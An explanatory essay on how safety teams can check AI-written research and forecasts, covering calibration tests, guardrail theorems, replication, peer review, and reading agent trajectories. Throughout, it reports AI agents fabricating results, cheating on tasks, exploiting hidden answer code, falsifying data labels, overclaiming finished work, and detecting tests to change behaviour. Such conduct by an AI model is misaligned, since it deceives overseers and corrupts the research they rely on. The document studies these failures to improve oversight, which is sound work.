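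Later theorems apply to many tests besides calibration. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) summarises a result that Sandroni published in 2003. If a test uses only the forecasts and the outcomes, and a perfectly informed forecaster would probably pass it, then a forecaster who knows nothing can probably pass it too, whatever happens. Olszewski and Sandroni later extended this result to tests without a fixed end date.

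Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, use game theory to explain why this happens for a related class of tests. The forecaster plays a game against an opponent who chooses how the outcomes arise. If the forecaster knew the opponent's plan, it could pass by reporting the true probabilities, because the test is designed to pass honest experts. Under certain technical conditions, the minimax theorem then guarantees a single randomised strategy that does almost as well against every plan, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the plan can pass too.

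These theorems mean that good calibration alone is weak evidence of knowledge. They assume that the forecaster knows the test, and they aren't evidence that trained AI systems behave this way. A well-informed forecaster can also stay calibrated while holding information back. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that vaguer forecasts pass the calibration test just as truthful ones do, provided that the vaguer ones are right on average.

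### Tests that are harder to pass without knowledge

Olszewski and Sandroni built a test that an ignorant forecaster can't always pass, whatever strategy it uses. The test requires the forecaster to state in advance what it would predict after every possible series of outcomes, which is impractical for a safety team. The researchers don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail it.

Another approach is to limit the situations the test has to cover. Sandroni and Shmaya found a test that ignorant forecasters can't be sure of passing when the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. A team can do something similar by collecting all the forecasts before any answers arrive. The forecaster then can't adjust later forecasts to correct its record, and one that knows nothing can't give forecasts that would be calibrated both if every event happened and if none did. This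 only works if the questions are largely independent. If all 300 answers depended on one coin toss, even an honest forecaster would give 50% to each and look badly calibrated.

Comparing forecasters also helps. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, which checks how often events happened for each combination of forecasts. In the earlier example of 100 honesty tests, one forecaster always gave a 30% chance of failure and was perfectly calibrated when judged alone. But of the 30 tests to which the other forecaster gave 80%, 24 failed, which is far more than 30%.

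Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass this test whatever the others do. If such a forecaster takes part, an ignorant one has a chance of passing only in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. The test helps only if at least one forecaster is well informed, so comparing two predictors with the same training and blind spots would reveal little about either.

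A checker can also require calibration within subgroups, which catches errors that cancel out overall. Suppose a predictor gives 80% to 200 statements, 100 about code and 100 about deception. If 95 of the code statements and 65 of the deception statements are true, the predictor is perfectly calibrated overall, since 160 of the 200 are true, but it is underconfident on code and badly overconfident on deception.

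Olszewski and Sandroni note that ignorant forecasters can learn to pass tests of this kind too. But to pass, they have to get the frequency in each group about right, so their forecasts contain some real information about the groups. The checker still has to think of the relevant groups and find dozens of settled questions for each.

### Scored questions and real ones

A forecaster that passes the test can also mislead when people use it on different kinds of questions. Paleka and colleagues found that about half of ForecastBench's 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. Skill at predicting whether a country will have more riots than usual next month may be weak evidence that a forecaster can predict whether a model will lie.

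Bengio and colleagues make a similar concession about the Scientist AI. They argue that with enough training, unjustified confidence should become very rare across the range of questions people will actually ask the predictor, but that it can still occur on particular questions. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when an experiment tests it under new conditions.

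To reduce the gap, a checker can draw test questions at random from those the team really asks, and settle as many as possible. The checker can also leave one whole kind of question out of the predictor's training and see how far its score drops on those questions. Neither method covers questions that never settle.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can change the event it predicts. If a predictor warns of a 70% chance of failure and the team prevents it by fixing the fault, the predictor looks overconfident. A forecast of a bank run may cause one and then look accurate.

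Bengio and colleagues deal with this through a consistency condition. For a statement y in context x, the system should publish a probability q only if

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

Q is the predictor's probability, and "do(publish q)" means supposing that the system has published q. The published number therefore has to be the one the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing it. For example, a share-price forecast should already include the market's reaction to it.

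More than one forecast may satisfy the condition. Suppose a bank run has a 90% chance if the published forecast is at least 50%, and a 5% chance otherwise. Then forecasts of 90% and 5% are both consistent, because each would be correct if published. Bengio and colleagues propose that ordinary code outside the predictor choose between them using explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm.

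There may also be no forecast that stays accurate once the team acts on it. Suppose the team fixes a fault only if the forecast chance of failure is at least 50%, and the true chance is 10% with the fix and 70% without it. Any forecast of 50% or more leads to the fix and is too high, while any lower forecast leaves the fault in place and is too low. Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing the number with roughly the smallest mismatch, which here is just under 50%. The team would then leave the fault alone, and the true chance of failure would be 70%. A better question in such cases is "How likely is failure if we leave the fault in?", because the answer doesn't depend on what the team does after reading it.

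The simplest way to protect the scoring is to keep the test forecasts sealed until the outcomes are known. The Scientist AI plan also protects training by never using the results of publishing a forecast as a reward in the same training run, so training doesn't favour predictors that make their own forecasts come true.

### Wrong only where it matters

The most worrying case is a predictor that is accurate on scored questions but deliberately wrong on a few important ones. An average score would hardly show this, because five completely wrong answers out of 10,000 raise the Brier score by at most 0.0005. A random audit of 300 answers has only about a 14% chance of including any of the five. Checkers can improve their chances of catching these errors by scoring the most important kinds of question separately and by making test questions look like ordinary ones. Test questions need this disguise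 because, as Bengio and colleagues note, some current AI systems can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

LawZero's main answer is that training is very unlikely to produce such a predictor. Its argument considers a harmful event that people specify, such as the system escaping human control. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of that event too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, its answers raise the risk of the event by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers.

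The argument has three steps:

1. Causing such harm takes many false "this is safe" judgements that fit together, or very large errors.
2. Among all the predictors with a similar training error, only a tiny share make that particular pattern of mistakes.
3. Training has no reason to seek them out, because it never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

The resulting theorem is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

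R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If both are small enough, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate R with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgements for each user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

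That figure depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. If a predictor wrongly believed that slowly growing dependence on a chatbot is harmless, that one belief could produce all 10,000 errors. The share of dangerous predictors might then be closer to 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They accept that a systematic misunderstanding of this kind would be dangerous. They argue, but haven't proved, that it would be rare because it would clash with other evidence.

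The argument also depends on several other conditions:

- Training must give enough weight to questions about safety.
- C must be small, which Bengio and colleagues argue is plausible but don't prove.
- Nobody may have chosen the training data to steer the predictor towards harm.
- A perfectly honest predictor must itself be safe behind the guardrail. Many releases could each carry an acceptable risk and still add up to an unacceptable one.

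Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The theorem also covers only a single predictor, not several that interact.

The argument is more reassuring for a guardrail that makes thousands of judgements than for a research forecast. In the honesty example, the team may release a model largely because of one answer, 0.93. If that answer is wrong, it could cause harm without any coordinated errors.

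## Checking finished research that can be rerun, replicated or proved

People can sometimes check finished research without waiting for an outcome, by rerunning its code, repeating its experiments, or having a computer check its proofs. This saves effort only if checking research takes much less work than doing it, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

### Is checking easier than producing?

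In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, including alignment research, so people don't have to solve every alignment problem themselves. They only need an aligned AI that can make more progress than they can, and then they can evaluate its work. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he admitted that people would struggle to find all the subtle bugs in a large body of AI-written code. But if another AI model points to a possible bug, a person can judge much more easily whether it is real.

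Some tasks are clearly much quicker to check than to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replies that the claim fails in general. He thinks people get the intuition from a class of problems called NP, which are, roughly, problems whose solutions are easy to check. Since they are easy to check by definition, they don't show that other problems are too. His counterexample is a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, because the author can stick to programs that obviously stop. Checking whether someone else's program stops can be extremely hard, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure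 can do it for every program.

A checker can get around this by rejecting any program that might not stop and asking for a simpler one. A safety team could likewise refuse any research that doesn't come in a form it can check. But this works only for properties that people know how to check. Someone who pays a contractor to write an app can see that it works, but not that it is free of security holes. Even stating precisely what "no security holes" means could take as much work as writing the app.

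In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to whether checking work is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate almost any kind of work. If it isn't, they will get work that is good in the ways they can check and possibly bad in others.

Leike's view is right about numbers that a script can recompute, scores on a hidden test, and proofs of precisely stated theorems. Wentworth's is right about claims that a paper has no hidden flaw, that its test measures the right thing, or that its result will carry over to a new situation.

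### Five checks on an experiment

Suppose the research agents' forty-page report for the honesty team includes an invented claim that a new training method cuts the model's false answers under pressure from 12% to 4%. The team can check this claim in five steps.

A check should start with a one-sentence claim that states the model, the test, the comparison and the size of the effect. "The method makes the model more honest" is too vague to check. A testable version would be "On these 400 questions, the trained model gives at least five percentage points fewer false answers than the untrained one, averaged over three training runs." Writing the claim this way often reveals that the conclusion is broader than the experiment. It also helps to settle the description in advance. Chen and colleagues had each agent write its paper before seeing any results, and stored that version so that the agent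 couldn't change its explanation later.

The team can then rerun the code and compare the numbers with those in the report. If they match, the agent didn't invent or miscopy them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went through the logs of two AI research projects for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and found five cases in which helper agents had made up or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five before the final draft. But rerunning the code also repeats its mistakes, such as a scoring script that counts every refusal to answer as an honest answer. Training also involves chance, so the team should repeat it with several random starting points and see how much the results vary.

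Next, someone has to compare the code with the method in the report. The report may describe training on 2,000 conversations when the code drops the 500 hardest. Chen and colleagues gave this job to an AI monitor, which rejected a method if the code differed materially from the paper or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Another monitor looked for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data. Approval applied only to that exact code, so an agent that edited its code had to get approval again. If the monitors are reliable, these checks show that the numbers come from the method described, but not that the method was a sensible way to answer the question.

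A test on held-out data, meaning data the agent never saw, shows whether the improvement extends beyond the questions the agent worked on. It also corrects for luck. Suppose an agent tries 150 equally good methods and the scores vary randomly. The method with the highest score will score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value by luck alone. On a new test, its expected score is its true value.

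Held-out data loses this advantage once someone uses it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used scores on the held-out benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so they relied on other evidence in those tests, including Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length. The improvement also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, and they checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions.

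The most demanding check is independent replication, in which another team writes its own code from the description. If the team gets a similar result, the original finding probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one program. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), which tests how well AI agents replicate machine-learning papers, also tested people. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs completed only 41% of the graded steps after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts. Grading an attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours.

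A replication can also fail by chance. If the original result only just reached the usual 5% significance level, and the true effect is exactly as large as reported, a replication of the same size has a 50% chance of reaching that level too. It would need about twice as much data for an 80% chance, since (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 1.96² ≈ 2. One failed replication is therefore weak evidence against a result, unless the replication was large.

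The table gives rough times for one report with about 4,000 lines of code. Only the replication time is measured, and the others are estimates for illustration.

| Check | What a pass shows | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | There is something definite to check | 1–2 hours |
| Rerun the code | The code produces the reported numbers | Under an hour if one script runs everything, days if parts are missing |
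| Compare code with description | The numbers come from the method described | About 10 hours at 400 lines an hour |
| Test on held-out data | The result extends beyond the data the agent used | Minutes per report, after days or weeks to build the test |
| Replicate independently | The result doesn't depend on one program | More than 48 hours |

AI agents can take over some of this work. Kirgis and colleagues mention 2026 research in which agents reproduced published studies far better than agents could two years earlier. People would then spend their time checking that the agent's replication was independent, since an agent that can read the original code may copy its mistakes.

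### Research with a score and research without one

These checks work best when a program can decide whether a method succeeded. In their 2026 study of automated weak-to-strong research, Wen and colleagues had several agents work in parallel to train a stronger AI model using only supervision from a weaker one. Software scored each attempt by how well the resulting model performed. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the study reported that the agents did better than humans in a limited comparison. Other checks were still needed, and Chen and colleagues cite the study as an example of automated researchers cheating.

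Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on a much stronger model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. With the best set, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. People could compare the two models quickly because the audit produced a number, but that number covers only those ten faults and doesn't measure overall alignment.

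Kirgis and colleagues studied research that no program could score. They used two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 received the main question from each paper, six days, and $3,000 to spend on AI use, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

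| Score from the original authors | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Both overall scores mean rejection, but the papers would probably have passed a rerun. The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed broken equipment, and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion.

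The problems were in the agents' choice of experiments and in their conclusions. The data-shift agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data. When they failed, it concluded that no such signal inside the model could help. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded this paper, called that step "a huge leap". In the personas paper, the agent had apparently hand-picked the traits it studied. A reviewer has to know what a better experiment would look like in order to notice such problems.

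Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, although this agent used real shifted data instead of artificial examples. The evidence is still thin because the study covered only two research questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Several of the study's researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

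The study also shows how much expertise this kind of checking can take. The graders had spent months on the same questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say that in-depth grading took days, which is why they could study only two papers. A safety team would rarely have a reviewer who had already done the research.

AI reviewers helped less than expected. They raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but mixed the fatal ones in with many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, perhaps because it recognised bad research. But the study included no good research, so we can't tell whether the reviewer would have rejected that too. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts.

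### How many errors reviewers find

Most reviewers of a finished paper just read it. Two experiments with medical journals measured how many errors they catch this way.

In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted and added eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and 221 returned a review. On average, the reviewers noticed two of the eight. Only 10% noticed four or more, and 16% noticed none.

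*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) reports a larger test, with 607 reviewers for the same journal. Each reviewer received three papers in turn, with nine major errors in each. They found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers between papers made little difference.

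Adding reviewers should help, but probably less than it would if they caught errors independently, because they tend to spot the same ones. If every reviewer had an independent 30% chance of spotting each error, seven reviewers would have a 92% chance of catching any particular one. In the second experiment, many reviewers noticed that the researchers had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, while other errors mostly went unnoticed. Seven reviewers could therefore all miss the same error.

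Both experiments are old, and the reviewers were unpaid volunteers who had only the text of the paper. A safety team with the code, the data and more time could do better, though in 2026 tests neither AI systems nor people working with AI reliably found flaws that researchers had planted in research code.

Reviewers also disagree about whether a paper is good enough. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Acceptance at a good conference is therefore weak evidence that a particular paper is sound. It is even weaker when papers are easy to produce, because a developer can submit many and mention only the ones that get in.

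### Machine-checked proof

Leike's claim holds most clearly for mathematical proofs, where people can avoid most of this reading. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in the language of a proof assistant, such as Lean, and the program checks that every step follows from the previous ones, however long the proof is. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so even an untrusted AI can supply it.

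People still have three things to confirm:

1. The formal statement, including all its definitions, means the same as the claim in the paper.
2. The proof has no gaps or extra assumptions. Lean lets an author leave a placeholder for an unfinished step, but it can also list everything that a proof assumes, so this takes only a moment.
3. The argument in the paper is the one that Lean checked, if readers want to rely on the argument as well as the theorem.

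The hardest part of checking a formal proof is usually confirming that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Suppose the honesty team wants a proof that a program never lets an agent read the hidden test. The formal statement covers "all valid requests", but a mistake in the definition means that no request counts as valid. Lean would accept the proof, since a statement about all valid requests is trivially true if there are none. The theorem would also be true of a program that let the agent read everything. To catch this mistake, a person has to read the definitions and try them on examples.

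Formal proof is also limited to claims that people can state formally. The team could use it for the program that protects the hidden test, but not to prove that the model is honest, because nobody has a formal definition of honesty that covers everything the team cares about.

OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, shows that a formal proof can differ from the paper it accompanies. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model took about 88 hours to find a solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. OpenAI published the solution on 8 September 2026 with a proof in Lean. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof didn't match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's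 approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mismatch is unlikely to invalidate the result. OpenAI said that its models might have found two different proofs. Lean had therefore not checked the argument that people would read in the paper to learn why the result is true.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

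The first errors turned up within a day of the manuscripts' release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript. Two others used a construction that depended on it, so OpenAI withdrew all three. According to Mint, the company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

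Those 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total. That figure counts only the errors that someone had found, and most of the manuscripts had received little or no independent checking, so it isn't an error rate. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that have no Lean version.

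Mathematicians have also found many of the manuscripts hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

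By late November, mathematicians still hadn't checked one of the best-known results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. According to a Russian summary, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the proof simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

Writing the manuscripts took far less time. OpenAI said that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If the 42% share applies to the 372 groups of results, about 215 have no formal proof. Checking those would take one expert more than four years if each needs a week. The real figure could be much higher, since experts in the right field are scarce and some proofs are very long.

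People helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs for OpenAI's earlier, smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and took responsibility for their correctness. Infobae reports that OpenAI described the 722 manuscripts in the later release as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. This left more of the checking to outside mathematicians.

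Later in October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, a framework that underlies modern particle physics. A committee of five physicists at first kept it private, saying they wanted to be convinced it was correct, but released it about a month later because the secrecy had caused controversy. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit writes that the published assessments of the Yang-Mills proof mainly checked that the Lean version matched the claims in words, and that the assessments of two related theories in the manuscript are highly incomplete. He also objects to OpenAI's description of part of the material as a unified completion of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, because the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. Woit is a harsh critic of the release and had not studied the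 whole document, but if he is right, the error is in the description of the theorem, which Lean can't check.

### More work than people can review

Research agents could put safety teams in the same position as these mathematicians. Companies that use AI to write software have already had to decide what to do when people can't review all of it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double its engineers' output, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that others usually review before the company accepts it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

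| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer coped mainly by approving roughly twice as many without comment, and still commented on about three a month. By these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

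The company didn't see an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that it later reversed fell slightly, and developers didn't need to fix AI-written changes unusually often in the following two weeks. He and colleagues caution that these measures can miss defects and long-term maintenance problems. The measures are also a poor guide to safety research. Bad code in a product often causes a visible fault that someone reports, but a wrong conclusion in a safety report may cause no visible problem until it is too late.

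The extra time per review is less clear. At this company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to get from the first human review to acceptance, but went through no more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Both comparisons are correlations, and people may use AI for different kinds of changes.

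Companies disagree about how much people should be involved in code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes one company's instructions to its agents, which forbid human review of code. Other developers want people to review certain kinds of change or to keep the final decision. In the study's survey, developers who used AI reviewers were no less likely than others to have trouble keeping up, and developers worried about relying on AI reviewers too much.

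AI research faces the same pressure. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore.

One proposal is to check whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. An independent auditor would pick some of an organisation's experiments and code changes and question the people who directed them, as examiners question a student about a thesis. The researchers would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and what the findings mean, without help from AI. They wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the field can. If they failed, work on that project would stop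 until they could show that they understood it.

The audits needn't take many hours, because auditors would examine only a sample of projects. But researchers wouldn't know which projects the auditors would choose, so they would have to spend time understanding all of them. An audit also tests only whether people understand the work, and a team could explain an experiment perfectly and still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

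## Checking how the research was done

A paper and its code can pass inspection and still mislead, because the checker sees only what the agent chose to hand over. The paper may report only the best of many runs. The agent may have reached a good score by a shortcut, or claimed to have done more than it did. To detect these problems, someone has to read the trajectory, the record of what the agent did.

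### Unreported attempts

Suppose an agent looks for a training method that makes the honesty team's model give fewer false answers. It tries 20 methods, none of which works, and compares each with the untrained model at the usual 5% significance threshold. Each comparison has a 95% chance of correctly showing no improvement. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all 20 show no improvement is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance of at least one apparent success is therefore about 64%.

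| Independent tries of a useless method | Chance of at least one apparent success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

If an agent tries several methods and reports only the one that did well by chance, readers see a single comparison with a significant result. Rerunning the code with the same settings would reproduce that result.

A team that knows how many tries there were can correct for them. With 20 tries, it can use a threshold of 0.25% (5% divided by 20) for each, which brings the chance of any false success back to just under 5%. Tries that share the same test questions tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of a false success is usually lower than in the table. Testing the winning method again on held-out questions works even if nobody knows the number of tries, as long as nobody repeats the new test until it succeeds.

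An agent can leave out runs without meaning to deceive. Researchers rightly discard runs that crashed or had a bug. But if an agent looks for bugs only when the result is disappointing, it will discard faulty runs with bad results and keep equally faulty runs with good results.

### Reading a trajectory

A checker can read a trajectory in four steps:

1. Count the attempts. An attempt is any run whose result the agent could see before deciding what to report, including runs that changed only the random starting point or the way of scoring. Computing records provide a second count. An agent that had one graphics processor for 48 hours, with half an hour per run, had time for 96 runs. If its paper mentions three, the checker should ask what happened in the other 46 hours.
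2. Find the decision points, where a different choice could have changed the conclusion. Common ones are changing the measure of success, dropping some of the data, blaming a bad result on a bug, and deciding to stop.
3. Compare what the agent did with what it reported. For each important claim, find the command that produced the evidence and look at its output. If the paper claims a test on three models, there should be three sets of results.
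4. Read a random sample of the remaining steps.

Agents can help with the second step. Bowkis and colleagues suggest requiring agents to flag their important decisions, but doubt that easier review will be enough by itself. An agent will also fail to flag any choice it didn't recognise as one.

The random sample is meant to catch mistakes that nobody thought to look for. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make errors that don't resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a checklist based on human mistakes wouldn't mention it.

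Reading a random sample of a trajectory's steps, like auditing a random sample of forecasts, will often miss rare problems. If five of a trajectory's 2,000 steps contain a serious problem, reading 200 at random gives only a 41% chance of seeing any of the five. Sampling works better for estimating how common cheating is across many trajectories. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of their 1,601 trajectories. A random sample of about 120 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the trajectories with cheating, but it would have missed most of them.

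There is little published evidence on how long this reading takes. Kirgis and colleagues needed days to grade each agent's paper in depth, but that included judging the quality of the research. Reading a 400-page trajectory at two minutes a page would take about 13 hours. The first three steps might take a few hours if the log is searchable. An agent that works for six days and runs hundreds of experiments, as those in the Kirgis study did, could leave a much longer record.

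### One set of runs, three results

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on reading what a model did. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon isn't how long the model itself runs. It therefore doesn't show how long the trajectories were.

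METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task didn't allow. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
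|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Someone who checked only whether the model's answers passed the tests would have got a figure near the highest. The lowest could also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed would still count as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

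METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and from benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied that the model was not far ahead of others. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of detected cheating is therefore hard to interpret without some evidence of how much the checkers miss.

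### How often models cheat or overclaim

Developers publish some of these rates in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. One test gives the model coding tasks that it can't complete honestly. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of such tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished.

Instructions make a large difference to how often an agent cheats. According to All Things How, telling Opus 4.7 not to cheat reduced its cheating rate from 45% to 12.5%, while the older Opus 4.6 went from 45% to only 37.5%. A published rate may therefore not apply to a team that gives its agents different instructions.

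Newer models generally do better on tests of honesty about their work. The figures below for OpenAI's models come from the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its release page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Those for Anthropic's models come from Digital Applied (2026), an agency that took them from Anthropic's system card. The four tests measure different things, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

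| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims about its own capabilities | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 4.2% |
| Dishonest summaries of coding work | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.17% |
| Minor misbehaviour in simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol: 19.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 13.6% |

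OpenAI also used coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, such as a model claiming to have run a check when it hadn't. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra.

The data-label test is the closest to research misconduct. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran it as a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or failed to correct them, so asking an agent whether it did the work properly can't replace reading the log.

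Apollo didn't treat Astra's low rate as strong evidence of good behaviour, partly because the model's reasoning often showed that it knew it was being evaluated. At the highest reasoning setting, this happened in about half of the samples.

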